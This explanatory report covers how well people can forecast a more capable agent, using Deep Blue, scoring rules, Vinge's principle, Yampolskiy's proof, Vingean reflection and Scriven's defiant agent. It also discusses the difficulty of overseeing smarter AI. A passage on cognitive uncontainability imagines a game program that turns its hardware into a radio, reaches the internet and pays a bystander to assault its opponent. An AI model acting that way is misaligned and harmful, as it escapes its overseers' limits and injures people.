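# Can humans forecast what a much smarter system will do, and how far ahead?

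## What it means to forecast a more capable agent

Forecasting a more capable agent means assigning probabilities to the actions of a person or machine that is better at the task than the forecaster, or to the results of those actions. Chess players face this problem when they play a stronger opponent, and people who oversee AI models face it wherever a model outperforms them. According to Vinge's principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, nobody can predict exactly what an agent smarter than themselves will do in a rich domain. That leaves room for forecasts that give a percentage instead of a single guess, or that predict the final result instead of the next step.

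### One position, three questions

On 4 May 1997 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played the second game of a match against Deep Blue, IBM's chess supercomputer. After 35 moves each side had a queen, two rooks, a bishop and seven pawns, and Deep Blue, playing White, was to move. Suppose a decent club player in the audience tries to forecast which move Deep Blue will play, what plan it will follow over the next ten moves or so, and who will win.

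Hartston (1997) reported in *Chess* that the grandmasters watching Deep Blue play Kasparov expected it to move its queen to b6 (36.Qb6) and then collect pawns. Deep Blue instead captured a pawn immediately with 36.axb5 and moved its bishop to e4 on the next move. Kasparov resigned after Deep Blue's 45th move.

That bishop move mattered more than the capture. *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Silver, 2015) reprints notes by the grandmaster John Nunn, who explains that Black's one hope was to advance the e5 pawn and free the bishop behind it. A white bishop on e4 blocks that pawn. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich recall in *A new era* that the move surprised many observers, who expected a computer to favor material and win pawns with the queen. So these observers had misjudged the plan as well as the move.

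When Silver gave the position to the best engines of 2015 (programs that play board games), they too chose 36.axb5, but they also rated 36.Qb6 well, provided that White followed it with the bishop move and left the pawns for later. So a spectator who guessed the queen move and expected the blockade would have been wrong about the move but right about the plan. A spectator could also have predicted that White would win without predicting either the move or the plan.

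The three questions call for different forecasts:

- An *action forecast* gives a probability to each thing the agent might do next. White had 33 legal moves here, so a complete one would hold 33 numbers.
- A *plan forecast* gives a probability to a course of play that several move orders could carry out, such as "White occupies e4 before chasing pawns with the queen".
- An *outcome forecast* gives a probability to each way things might end, whatever actions lead there.

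Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* gives an everyday example of forecasting an outcome without being able to forecast the actions that lead to it. A friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor does not know. The visitor cannot predict which way the car will turn at each junction, but is nearly certain where it will end up. That certainty depends on the friend wanting the visitor to catch the flight, being a competent driver and knowing the city. One reader objected that this is unremarkable, since anyone can forecast that a thermostat will keep a room at 20°C without knowing when the heating will come on. The objection seems right, and it helps explain why such forecasts work. The system's actions vary with the circumstances, but the result stays the same because the system corrects towards it. If the boiler is broken, the forecast fails even if the forecaster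 knows the thermostat's setting.

### More capable at what?

In this report, an agent is more capable than a forecaster in a given domain if it reliably reaches its goals there better than the forecaster would. The definition specifies a domain because an agent can be more capable in one but not in others. Deep Blue, for example, excelled at chess but could not drive a car.

Chess has an unusually good measure of this. The Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised, turns a difference in playing strength into an expected score:

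$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

Here $D$ is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.50. A lead of 100 points raises it to 0.64, and a lead of 200 raises it to 0.76. *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* (Regan, 2025) puts a bright beginner at 1000, a good club player at 1600, a master at 2200 and a contender for the world title at 2800. The engine Stockfish 16 is rated 3544, which is 744 points above the title contender, so its expected score against the contender is 0.986.

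That last figure is rough because ratings are strictly comparable only among players in the same pool, and engines mostly play other engines. The formula also tends to underestimate the weaker side's chances. And an expected score doesn't determine how often each side will win. A score of 0.75 could mean winning three out of four games and losing the other, or winning half and drawing half.

Still, this outcome forecast needs only two numbers and no knowledge of how either player moves. The difficulty of guessing Deep Blue's next move depends on the gap in skill between Deep Blue and the person guessing, while the difficulty of guessing the result depends on the gap between Deep Blue and its *opponent*. For a club player in the audience, the first gap was enormous. The second was small, since Kasparov had won their 1996 match by 4–2 and Deep Blue won the 1997 match by 3½–2½. Before play began,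 the spectator therefore had little basis for predicting either the moves or the result.

### Scoring a probability

A probabilistic forecast spreads 100% over all the possible results, so judging it takes more care than judging a single guess, which is either right or wrong. One criterion is *calibration*, which means that events given a 70% chance, for example, should happen about 70% of the time. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, distinguish this from sharpness, which is how tightly the forecast concentrates its probability. A good forecaster is as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

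Two standard scores reward both qualities at once. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the *Brier score* in 1950. If $q_r$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to the result that happened, and the other $q_j$ are the probabilities on everything else, then

$$B = (1 - q_r)^2 + \sum_{j \neq r} q_j^2 .$$

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. The *logarithmic score*, which dates back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, depends only on the probability $q_r$ that the forecaster gave to the result that happened: $L = \ln(1/q_r)$. It is 0 for a forecaster who was certain and right, and infinite for one who had called the result impossible. Lower is better for both scores, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) describes as the usual convention in recent work.

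In a simplified version of move 36, White has only four candidates: the queen move Qb6, the capture axb5, the immediate bishop move Be4 and a quiet king move, Kh2. A confident forecaster is almost sure of Qb6, while a cautious one also favors it but gives the other moves more probability. The baseline, the simple forecast that any other must beat, gives each move a 25% chance. The numbers are invented.

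| Forecaster | Qb6 / axb5 / Be4 / Kh2 | Brier if Qb6 | Brier if axb5 | Log if Qb6 | Log if axb5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 85 / 5 / 5 / 5% | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.16 | 3.00 |
| Cautious | 40 / 30 / 20 / 10% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.20 |
| Equal odds | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

Deep Blue took the pawn, so the confident forecaster comes last, far behind someone who knew nothing. But one move is weak evidence of forecasting skill, since the same forecaster would have been far ahead if Deep Blue had played Qb6. Scores are informative only when averaged over many positions.

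Suppose that in a long run of similar positions the four kinds of move occur 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. The cautious forecaster's probabilities are then correct, and their Brier score averages 0.70, compared with 0.75 for equal odds and 0.99 for the confident forecaster. The logarithmic score gives the same order, at 1.28, 1.39 and 1.86.

Nobody could have beaten 0.70 in that run without knowing more about the individual positions. Write $p_i$ for the true probabilities and $q_i$ for the forecaster's. A little algebra on the formula that *Predicating Predictivity* (2019), a blog post on scoring chess forecasts, derives for the average Brier score turns it into

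$$\Big(1 - \sum_i p_i^2\Big) + \sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2 .$$

The first part is a penalty that even a perfect forecaster receives, because the events themselves are uncertain. The second part is the forecaster's error, which is zero only when every $q_i$ equals $p_i$. Overstating or understating confidence therefore worsens the expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property *strictly proper*.

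Counting hits is the more obvious method, but it doesn't account for how confident a forecaster is. The confident and the cautious forecaster both name Qb6 as the most likely move, so their hit rates are always the same, even though one of them does worse than a forecaster who knows nothing. Chess research still often reports hit rates, which are easy to collect. They measure whether people can name the move, but not whether people know how unsure to be.

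Even proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives the example of a football match in which Brazil beats Ghana. One forecaster had given Brazil a 50% chance of a win, 30% of a draw and 20% of a loss, and the other had said 55%, 45% and 0%. The second gets the better logarithmic score because they put more on the actual result, but the first gets a slightly better Brier score because they spread the rest more evenly.

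### Baselines, skill and horizons

Equal odds are automatically calibrated. If a forecaster gives each of White's 33 legal moves a probability of 1 in 33, and does the same in every position with 33 legal moves, exactly 1 in 33 of those moves will be played, because one move is played each time. The forecaster only needs to know which moves are legal. But the forecast is useless, because it gives every move the same probability.

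Readers of the essay *Expected Creative Surprises* disagreed about whether this counts as calibration. One described a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. Someone who always says 50–50 looks calibrated, because half of all the outcomes given 50% do happen. If they instead say 49.9% for heads and 50.1% for tails, they look badly calibrated, because the outcomes given 49.9% happen 99% of the time. The 50–50 forecast looks calibrated only when heads and tails are counted together. Grouping forecasts by what they are about (heads separately from tails, or captures from quiet moves) reveals the error. Calibration is therefore worth checking within such groups, though it is never enough on its own.

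The remedy is to measure improvement over the baseline. *Skill* is how much better a forecast scores than its baseline, and for a score where perfection is 0 the usual formula is

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{forecaster's average score}}{\text{baseline's average score}} .$$

A perfect forecast has a Brier skill of 1, the baseline has 0, and any forecast worse than the baseline has a negative skill. In the four-move run, the cautious forecaster's skill is 0.07 and the confident forecaster's is −0.32. If the favourite had come up 85% of the time and the other moves 5% each, the confident forecaster's skill would have been 0.64.

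Skill also makes comparisons fairer, because some situations are easier to forecast than others. *Predicating Predictivity* points out that a forecaster in Las Vegas who says every day that it won't rain will be right about 90% of the time, and deserves no credit for it. The usual baseline for weather is the climate record, so a forecast of Seattle's temperature on 4 July is compared with past temperatures there on that date. Equal odds on every legal chess move are a much easier baseline to beat. One of White's 33 moves puts the queen on c5, where Black can take it in exchange for a bishop, and a beginner who rules out blunders like that already shows some skill. A positive skill score therefore means little unless the baseline is known. Gneiting and Raftery also warn that skill scores are generally not proper even when the underlying score is, so a forecaster can sometimes gain by reporting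 probabilities that differ from what they believe. For the Brier skill score, that gain approaches zero as the number of independent forecasts grows.

A measure of skill gives "how far ahead?" a definite meaning. The *forecast horizon* is the lead time at which skill falls below a stated threshold. Lead time is measured in days for the weather and in moves for a game. Suppose a forecaster's skill is 0.30 for the next move, 0.08 for the second and 0.03 for the third. The horizon is two moves with a threshold of 0.10 and three with a threshold of 0.05, so a horizon is hard to interpret without its threshold.

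Forecasts of an agent's actions quickly become less reliable the further ahead they go, because errors compound. In 1997, the grandmasters expected a line of six moves, counting both players'. If they had a 60% chance of predicting each move correctly, they would get the whole line right about 5% of the time. A forecast of the game's outcome from Elo ratings does not lose accuracy this way, and it can be made before the game starts.

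### Why weather, and why engines

Weather forecasting is a useful comparison because meteorologists have issued forecasts, checked them and published the scores for decades. They developed many of the methods used to score forecasts. They also have a long record of how far ahead their forecasts have skill, often measured with a statistic called anomaly correlation, and of how that range has changed. No comparable record exists for forecasts of intelligent agents.

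Chess engines can serve as the more capable agents. They play far better than any human, everyone knows their goal, and anyone can check a prediction against the move the engine makes. Regan, who models chess decisions at the University at Buffalo, similarly argues that chess is a good place to study thinking because it has many players and games, real competition, clear goals and reproducible results.

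Engines can also be used to test how well a stronger player predicts a weaker one. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) took 15 versions of Stockfish, each limited to searching a different number of moves ahead, and measured how often each one matched human players' moves. The stronger versions generally predicted people better than the weaker ones did, at almost every level of human skill. But even engines of nearly equal strength can't always predict each other. In the tests that *Predicating Predictivity* describes, leading engines agreed on the best move barely 75–80% of the time, so a human who can't name an engine's move every time is missing a standard that other engines also miss.

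A game-playing engine picks each move for its effect on the result, so a spectator can be surer of how the game will end than of the next move. The atmosphere has no goals, so weather forecasters can't rely on this.

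## Why Deep Blue's next move could not be fully predicted

Vinge's principle grew out of a problem in writing fiction. Vernor Vinge's early story "Bookworm, Run!" features a chimpanzee with artificially boosted intelligence. Vinge never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first human to receive the same treatment. When he tried something similar, the magazine editor John Campbell turned it down: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

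An author can give a character only the plans that the author can think of. The author can still make the character seem smarter by spending a week on a reply that the character finds in a second, or by inventing the solution first and building the problem around it. A spectator trying to predict the next move in a chess match can do neither, because the clock is running and the players decide the position.

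### The copying argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky turned Vinge's remark into an argument about Deep Blue. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, states it in a few lines. Applied to the club player in the audience, it goes like this:

1. Suppose the club player can predict Deep Blue's move in every position it might face.
2. The club player sits down at a board, asks on each turn what Deep Blue would do there, and makes that move.
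3. The club player now plays exactly as Deep Blue does, and so gets results just as good.
4. But Deep Blue reliably gets better results than the club player. So the supposition is false, and there are positions where the club player would predict wrongly.

Arbital limits the argument to games too complicated for perfect play and to forecasters working without a machine's help. Step 2 also assumes that anyone who knows the right move can make it, which is true in chess but not in many other activities. A spectator who could predict every shot of a tennis champion still couldn't hit them. The argument therefore fails for tennis, and it covers only the part of an agent's superiority that lies in choosing what to do.

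A player as strong as Deep Blue might still fail to predict its moves, because that would require anticipating its mistakes as well as its good moves. Even leading engines sometimes choose different moves in the same position.

### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy presented the same reasoning as a general impossibility result in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He calls an intelligent system unpredictable if people cannot "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions it will take, even if they know its ultimate goals. In his proof, a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can make such predictions.

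The subtitle of the 2020 journal version of *Unpredictability of AI* states the result more exactly: "On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent". The word "all" matters because the proof shows only that a forecaster's best guesses about the agent cannot be right in every situation. It does not establish how many guesses must be wrong, and a single wrong one would be consistent with it.

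The copying argument does support a somewhat stronger conclusion, that wrong forecasts must account for the whole difference in strength between the agent and someone who plays their own forecasts of its moves. The two play differently only where a forecast is wrong. These errors can account for the difference by being frequent or by being serious.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a person plays a 40-move game against Deep Blue by always making the move they expect Deep Blue would make in their position. They are right 60% of the time, and each miss worsens their position by 0.2 pawns on average. They miss 16 times and give up 16 × 0.2 = 3.2 pawns, roughly the value of a knight or a bishop. With about 33 legal moves to choose from, as in the position at move 36, a random guess would be right only 3% of the time. So a person can predict Deep Blue's moves far better than chance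 and still almost certainly lose to it.

Changing the numbers shows how loosely accuracy and strength are connected:

| Moves predicted correctly | Misses in 40 moves | Average loss per miss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16 | 0.2 pawns | 3.2 pawns |
| 90% | 4 | 0.2 pawns | 0.8 pawns |
| 97.5% | 1 | 5 pawns | 5 pawns |
| 60% | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The share of Deep Blue's moves that someone predicts correctly is a poor guide to how well they play. Someone who misses 16 moves out of 40 can play as well as Deep Blue if every move they choose instead is equally good, whereas a single miss can lose the game badly if it gives away a rook. This holds even though the losses from mistakes don't simply add up in real games, since a further mistake in a hopeless position changes nothing.

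Yampolskiy accepts that his proof leaves room for probabilistic forecasts of a smarter system's actions that are better than random. He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the forecaster's surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence. The proof doesn't support this, and there are counterexamples. A player who moves at random is much weaker than Deep Blue but harder to predict, and some of Deep Blue's moves, such as recapturing a queen, surprise nobody.

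A later essay, *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*, calls the earlier arguments brief and informal, and tries to improve on them by starting from an agent's model of its environment. Acting well in a complex environment takes a good model, so a more intelligent agent has a better one. To predict that agent, a less intelligent forecaster would need to reproduce the better model using a worse one, which the essay treats as a contradiction. This works against complete prediction, as Yampolskiy's version does, but not against partial prediction, because a model that is worse overall can still be right about a particular case. A forecaster may also know things about the agent that have little to do with modeling its environment, such as which chess openings its programmers loaded into it. The essay considers it conceivable but implausible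 in practice that a forecaster could make up for a worse model by using a simpler or faster one.

Vinge at times claimed more than the principle named after him. In a 1993 essay he wrote of science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to imagine what would follow superhuman intelligence. Yampolskiy reprints two objections. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought some things would still be predictable, for example that a superintelligence would colonize space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that competing agents would behave somewhat as economic theory predicts. The physicist Michael Nielsen proposed using the laws of physics to rule out possibilities. Nobody can check these forecasts yet, but they are compatible with the proof because they concern broad outcomes and limits rather than particular actions.

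### RandomBlue

A person playing Deep Blue is unsure of its next move but nearly certain that it will win. A thought experiment by Yudkowsky shows that this certainty doesn't come from the person's predictions of individual moves. On each turn, the person writes down a probability for every move Deep Blue might make. An imaginary player called RandomBlue then picks its move at random, using those probabilities.

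In every position, the person therefore makes the same forecast for Deep Blue's next move as for RandomBlue's, but they expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

Suppose the person gives a total probability of 5% to moves that appear to lose a piece for nothing, in case Deep Blue has found a sacrifice that they missed, and suppose this 5% is well calibrated. Deep Blue and RandomBlue will then make such moves equally often. But Deep Blue makes one when its search has found that the sacrifice works, while RandomBlue makes one because it draws moves at random from the person's probabilities, and it usually loses the piece. Over 40 moves, RandomBlue has an 87% chance of making at least one such move. A surprising move should therefore make the person more pessimistic if it comes from Deep Blue and more hopeful if it comes from RandomBlue. RandomBlue is probably weaker even than the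 person who supplies its probabilities, because that person always plays the move they think best and RandomBlue only sometimes does.

There is something odd about holding both outcome forecasts at once. Write $p(m_t \mid h_t)$ for the probability of move $m_t$ given all the moves $h_t$ before it, and suppose the person has such forecasts for both sides. The probability of a complete game $g$ is the product of the probabilities of its moves, so

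$$P(\text{opponent wins}) = \sum_{g \,\in\, \text{opponent's wins}} \; \prod_t p(m_t \mid h_t).$$

The right-hand side contains only action forecasts. If those forecasts are the same for both opponents, and the person plays the same way against both, the two chances of winning must also be equal.

The person can believe otherwise only because they can't calculate the sum, which would have about $10^{121}$ terms for a game with 33 options on each turn and 40 moves by each side. They instead forecast the result from Deep Blue's record and from knowing that its programmers built it to win. Someone who could calculate everything would have no such conflict. They would know which sacrifices work and put their probability on those, so choosing moves by a lottery with their probabilities would produce superb play.

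*MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, a research plan from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates this kind of ignorance with a box containing a contraption that takes in a ball and drops it out of one of two chutes. A person may know exactly how the contraption is built and still not know which chute the ball will come out of, because the mechanism is too complicated to follow. The agenda calls such a person *logically uncertain*. Standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, since it assumes that anyone who knows the facts also knows everything that follows from them.

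Arbital uses *Vingean uncertainty* to describe the state of mind of someone facing Deep Blue. The more confident they are in the program's strength, the surer they are that it will win and the less sure they are of its next move. This depends on their knowing what the program is trying to do and on its opponent being weaker. Even confident forecasts of outcomes have sometimes been wrong.

### Solved games, ties and copies

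The principle does not apply in some domains. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of tic-tac-toe. A person who knows the basic strategy plays perfectly, so no agent can be more capable at the game, and even a perfect player can only draw against that person.

Even so, the person can't always predict a perfect opponent. All nine opening moves in tic-tac-toe lead to a draw with best play, so a perfect player might start anywhere. The same is true in chess when several moves are equally good, or so nearly equal that the engine's choice depends on some detail of its program, such as which move it examined first. Failing to predict that choice isn't a result of being less capable, and someone who plays their own forecasts, as in the last row of the table above, does no worse for getting it wrong.

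Chess endgames allow a cleaner test. Programmers have worked backwards from checkmate to build *tablebases*, databases that give the result of every position with up to seven pieces, assuming best play. Some of these wins take more than 500 moves, and no human could find them unaided. With a tablebase, a beginner can play all of them perfectly and can partly predict a strong engine's moves. The engine will almost certainly play the winning move if there is only one, but if there are six, the tablebase narrows the forecast to those six and may not narrow it further. A similar table for the full game would have to cover more than $10^{40}$ positions.

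This shows that the beginner needed to know the consequences of each move, and could look those up without becoming cleverer or understanding the engine. It isn't really a counterexample, since Arbital's conditions exclude machine help.

A reader of the Arbital entry pointed out that a person could in principle predict Deep Blue's exact move by working through its calculations on paper. Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions per second, so a person working through one position per second, without sleep, would need over three years to reproduce a single second of its search. Whether this method refutes the principle depends on what "more capable" means. If the person has to play under the same clock as Deep Blue, they remain a much weaker player, because reproducing three minutes of its search, about the time for one move, would take them more than 500 years. If they have unlimited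 time, they can play as well as Deep Blue, and the principle no longer applies to them. The principle therefore needs a time limit to be both true and interesting.

A second computer running the same program removes most of the delay. A person with this copy is as capable as the original, so the copying argument doesn't rule out an exact forecast. In practice, the copy needs the same settings, the same time on the clock and the same record of the game so far. Even then, engines that divide their search among many processors can choose different moves in the same position because of tiny differences in timing. The copy also has to produce its answer before the original moves for the forecast to be useful.

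Looking further ahead is harder because Deep Blue's later moves depended on Kasparov's replies. A copy of Deep Blue would have given its next move but not the one after that. Someone could run the copy once for each possible reply. If Kasparov had 30 replies to choose from on each turn, it would take 30 runs to cover the following move and 900 to cover the one after. The forecaster would then know what Deep Blue would do in each case, but would still need to predict Kasparov's replies.

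Yampolskiy cites two results from computer science in support of unpredictability, but both still allow someone to predict a program's behavior by running it. Rice's theorem establishes that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given nontrivial behavior. This limit applies to stupid programs as much as to clever ones, and anyone can still run a particular chess engine for three minutes to see what it plays. Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility is that some processes have no shortcut, so the only way to learn what they will do is to run them. That allows prediction by running a copy but rules out anything quicker. Yampolskiy also cites Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible systems become predictable when described coarsely, without the small-scale detail. This resembles forecasting the result of a chess game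 without forecasting its moves, though the systems they studied had no goals.

### Options that are not on the list

Someone forecasting a chess move starts with a complete list of legal moves. Outside games there is usually no such list, and the agent may do something the forecaster never considered. Yudkowsky calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* when people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds. On the board, a strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice, but it isn't in the wider world, because the novice knows it won't reach out and knock the pieces over.

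In a stronger version of this problem, people wouldn't recognize the strategy as good even if they saw it in advance. Yudkowsky's example is a person in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They might think of running cold river water over its surfaces, or at least understand why that would work. A sketch of an air conditioner would mean nothing to them, because they don't know the physics behind it. They could judge it unlikely to cool the house, but for the wrong reason.

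A program can be uncontainable without being more capable than people. As Yudkowsky notes, it may surprise people by searching options they rarely think of, even if it is worse than they are overall. So a surprising action is weak evidence of superior ability unless it also succeeds.

A forecaster who leaves an action off the list in effect gives it a probability of zero, so if it happens, their logarithmic score is infinite. They can avoid this by adding an entry for "something else". If that entry has 10% and something else happens, the score is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, which is bad but finite. The forecaster can also check over time whether "something else" happens 10% of the time. But the entry doesn't help anyone prepare for the particular thing that happens, and the 10% may become badly wrong if the agent learns something new.

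How much this matters depends on how well people understand the domain, and Yampolskiy quotes arguments on both sides. Human psychology is complicated and only partly understood, and people keep discovering surprising ways to influence each other, so a more capable agent would probably find others. People in the 10th century couldn't have anticipated the methods of the 20th, and there is no particular reason to think today's knowledge is complete. But chemistry is understood well enough that even an extremely capable agent should be unable to turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents.

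Exclusions like that one are useful, but they hold only if the system stays within the domain. Tic-tac-toe is fully predictable in the sense that a competent human never loses. Yudkowsky imagines a program that manipulates its own transistors to act as a radio, connects to the internet, and pays a bystander $20,000 to punch its human opponent. The example is silly, but the world always offers more options than the rules of a game allow. A forecast based on the rules assumes that the agent can't, or won't, use those other options.

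### Approving a successor

Designers of capable agents must decide whether to switch an agent on without knowing what it will do. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* uses Deep Blue's programmers as the example. They didn't know what moves it would make against Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, and from that they could justifiably conclude that it would try to win and would do so effectively. That wasn't enough to forecast the result, since they could have concluded the same before the 1996 match, which Deep Blue lost.

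The problem becomes harder when the designer is a machine that modifies its own program or builds a more capable successor. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call reasoning about such a successor *Vingean reflection*. Their main point, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015), is that the original agent has to reason about its successor abstractly, because if it could predict its actions in detail, it would already be as smart as the successor.

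They add that expected utility maximization, the usual model of a rational agent, fails to reflect this. In that model, an agent that is considering a successor design $d$ would calculate something like

$$EU(d) = \sum_o P(o)\, U(o, d(o)),$$

where $o$ is what the successor might observe, $d(o)$ is what it would then do, and $U$ is how good the result would be. The formula requires $d(o)$ for every $o$, so the agent has to work out everything that its successor would do. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* makes the same complaint about backwards induction, where a player works out the last move of a game first and then reasons back to the present.

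Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with the same goals, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. In a simple version, an agent acts only after proving that the action will achieve its goal, and it considers building a successor that follows the same rule. The agent can't list the successor's actions, but it can try to reason about all of them together: the successor will take an action only after proving that it achieves the goal, so the action will achieve the goal.

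The "therefore" is hard to justify because of a problem called the *Löbian obstacle*. The first agent has to trust that whatever its successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, which is closely related to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent and sufficiently powerful formal system can prove "if this statement is provable in this system, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. So if the successor uses the same axioms, the first agent can't approve the successor's proofs in advance without finding them itself, which is what it was trying to avoid. It can trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation is weaker than the one before.

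Making trust easier can cause the opposite problem. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows this with the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, and it doesn't matter when. Today it reasons that tomorrow's version of itself will make sure the button gets pressed, so it can safely wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button, though each predicts that it will get pressed.

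Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the Löbian obstacle in their formal setting, but called their extension to probabilities very crude and left the general problem open. Yudkowsky also said the paper was very far from how a realistic AI would work. They used proofs because small risks accumulate over many modifications. If each modification had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 modifications would be about 63%. A proof carries no such separate risk at each step, provided its axioms are true.

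More recent proposals keep parts of this approach. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, the computer scientist Nada Amin argues that progress in verification and language models makes it worth revisiting self-modifying programs, with a proof required for each modification. A technical note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, instead relaxes the assumption that an agent knows exactly what its best future action will be. If that knowledge is off by an amount ε, the agent can establish only that no self-modification is better by more than ε. It could fully trust its future self only if the error shrank to zero as the agent learned.

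## An agent that can react to the forecast

Even a simple agent can be unpredictable if it can react to the forecast. Suppose a toy robot is about to turn left or right at a fork, and a forecaster has to write "left" or "right" on a card beforehand. The robot scans the card and turns the other way. The forecaster will be wrong every time, even if they know every line of the robot's program and own the fastest computer in the world.

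In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) reduce this kind of situation to an equation. If $P$ is the forecast and $A$ is the action, with 0 for left and 1 for right, a correct forecast requires $P = A$, but the robot's program guarantees $A = 1 - P$. Together these give $P = 1 - P$, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies.

The robot is deterministic. If the forecaster always writes "left" when stuck, everyone in the room, including the forecaster, knows that the robot will turn right. But the forecaster can't write "right" on the card without making the forecast false. A bystander can write it on a second card, as long as the robot never scans that card.

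### Scriven's argument

The robot depends on someone showing it the card. The philosopher Michael Scriven argued that an agent could react to a forecast without being shown it. His paper *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) starts with forecasts that can make themselves false. An insurer who refuses to cover a driver with a bad record has in effect predicted another serious accident. The driver could work out that prediction without being told, and may take more care as a result.

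Scriven then described an agent that does this systematically. It chooses rationally between at least two options and is able to take any of them. It cares more about proving the forecaster wrong than about which option it ends up with. And it knows all the information that the forecaster is using, and has time to work out what that information implies before it has to choose. The argument then runs as follows:

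1. Suppose the forecaster's information implies that the agent will turn left, and that this is true.
2. The agent has the same information, so it works out that the forecaster expects it to turn left.
3. It wants to prove the forecaster wrong, so it turns right.
4. This contradicts step 1. So the information either implies a false forecast or implies no forecast at all.

Mathematicians call this a *diagonal* construction, after Georg Cantor's proof that no list can contain every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Cantor built a sequence that differs from the first sequence on the list in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on, so it can't be on the list. Scriven's agent similarly chooses its action to differ from whatever the forecaster concludes.

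Scriven thought this went further than the familiar advice to keep some forecasts secret: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." He compared the result to Gödel's theorem, which shows that when a formal system is strengthened to prove a statement it couldn't prove before, there is always another it still can't prove. Similarly, learning more about the agent makes new forecasts possible, but once the agent knows what the forecaster has learned, it can defeat those too.

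### Who finishes calculating first?

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson found that this argument tacitly assumes that the agent and the forecaster can both finish their calculations. They call this assumption the *Compatibility Premise* and see no reason to accept it. The agent has to finish working out what the forecaster will conclude. The forecaster also has to finish, or a failed forecast shows only that this particular forecaster lacked the computing power. But each calculation is partly about the other, so the amount of work each side needs depends on how much the other does.

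Suppose that following someone else's calculation takes an hour longer than the calculation itself. If a forecaster calculates for 10 hours, an agent needs 11 to duplicate the work. But the forecaster needs 12 hours to follow an agent that calculates for 11, so 10 weren't enough to reach a forecast. They can't both have enough time to finish. A forecaster with 12 hours finishes and is right if the agent has 11, but runs out of time and has to guess if the agent has 13.

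So for every agent of this kind there could be a forecaster with enough computing power to predict it, and for every forecaster there could be an agent with enough to avoid being predicted. Scriven made the stronger claim that there could be a single agent that no forecaster could predict. Giving the agent unlimited time doesn't establish that claim either, because the forecaster could then have unlimited time too. Unless both could finish, they would go on calculating about each other forever.

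Lewis and Richardson point out that the common suggestion of working out a prediction and then reversing it doesn't help against an agent that can keep up with the forecaster's reasoning. However many times the forecaster reverses the prediction, the agent works out the same final version and defies it.

Rummens and Cuypers object that computing power doesn't matter if the forecaster has to commit by a fixed time and the agent then sees the forecast. That seems right for the toy robot, which only reads the forecast and does the opposite. Lewis and Richardson's reply applies to agents that have to infer the forecast, where the side with more computing power has the advantage.

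A fixed time also matters because a fast enough forecaster could otherwise wait until the agent can no longer react. If the robot needs a tenth of a second to scan the card and turn, a forecast made a twentieth of a second before it turns can be correct. Rummens and Cuypers think this hardly counts as prediction, but it does set a forecast horizon. Someone who has to show this robot the forecast can predict its behavior no further ahead than its reaction time.

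### When defiance fails

If a forecaster keeps a forecast secret, an agent that can't infer it can't react to it. Scriven adds that a forecaster with secret information about an opponent should save it until a lot is at stake, because acting on it reveals it.

An agent also won't defy a forecast if it has no reason to. In the earlier example, the friend driving to the airport won't go somewhere else after hearing that the passenger expects to arrive there. Deep Blue would likewise have gained nothing by avoiding a move just because the grandmasters expected it. Chess players take turns and see the whole board, so a winning move still wins even if the opponent expected it.

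Some forecasts are too vague to defy. The robot can't falsify "it will turn left or right", and a forecaster facing a defiant agent with 33 options could safely tell a colleague that it won't choose the one on the card, though that rules out only one option. An agent also can't defy everyone at once. If one forecaster says left and another says right, one of them will be correct. Scriven notes that, in general, an agent with n options can prove at most n − 1 forecasters wrong if they all make different predictions.

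### Writing a percentage on the card

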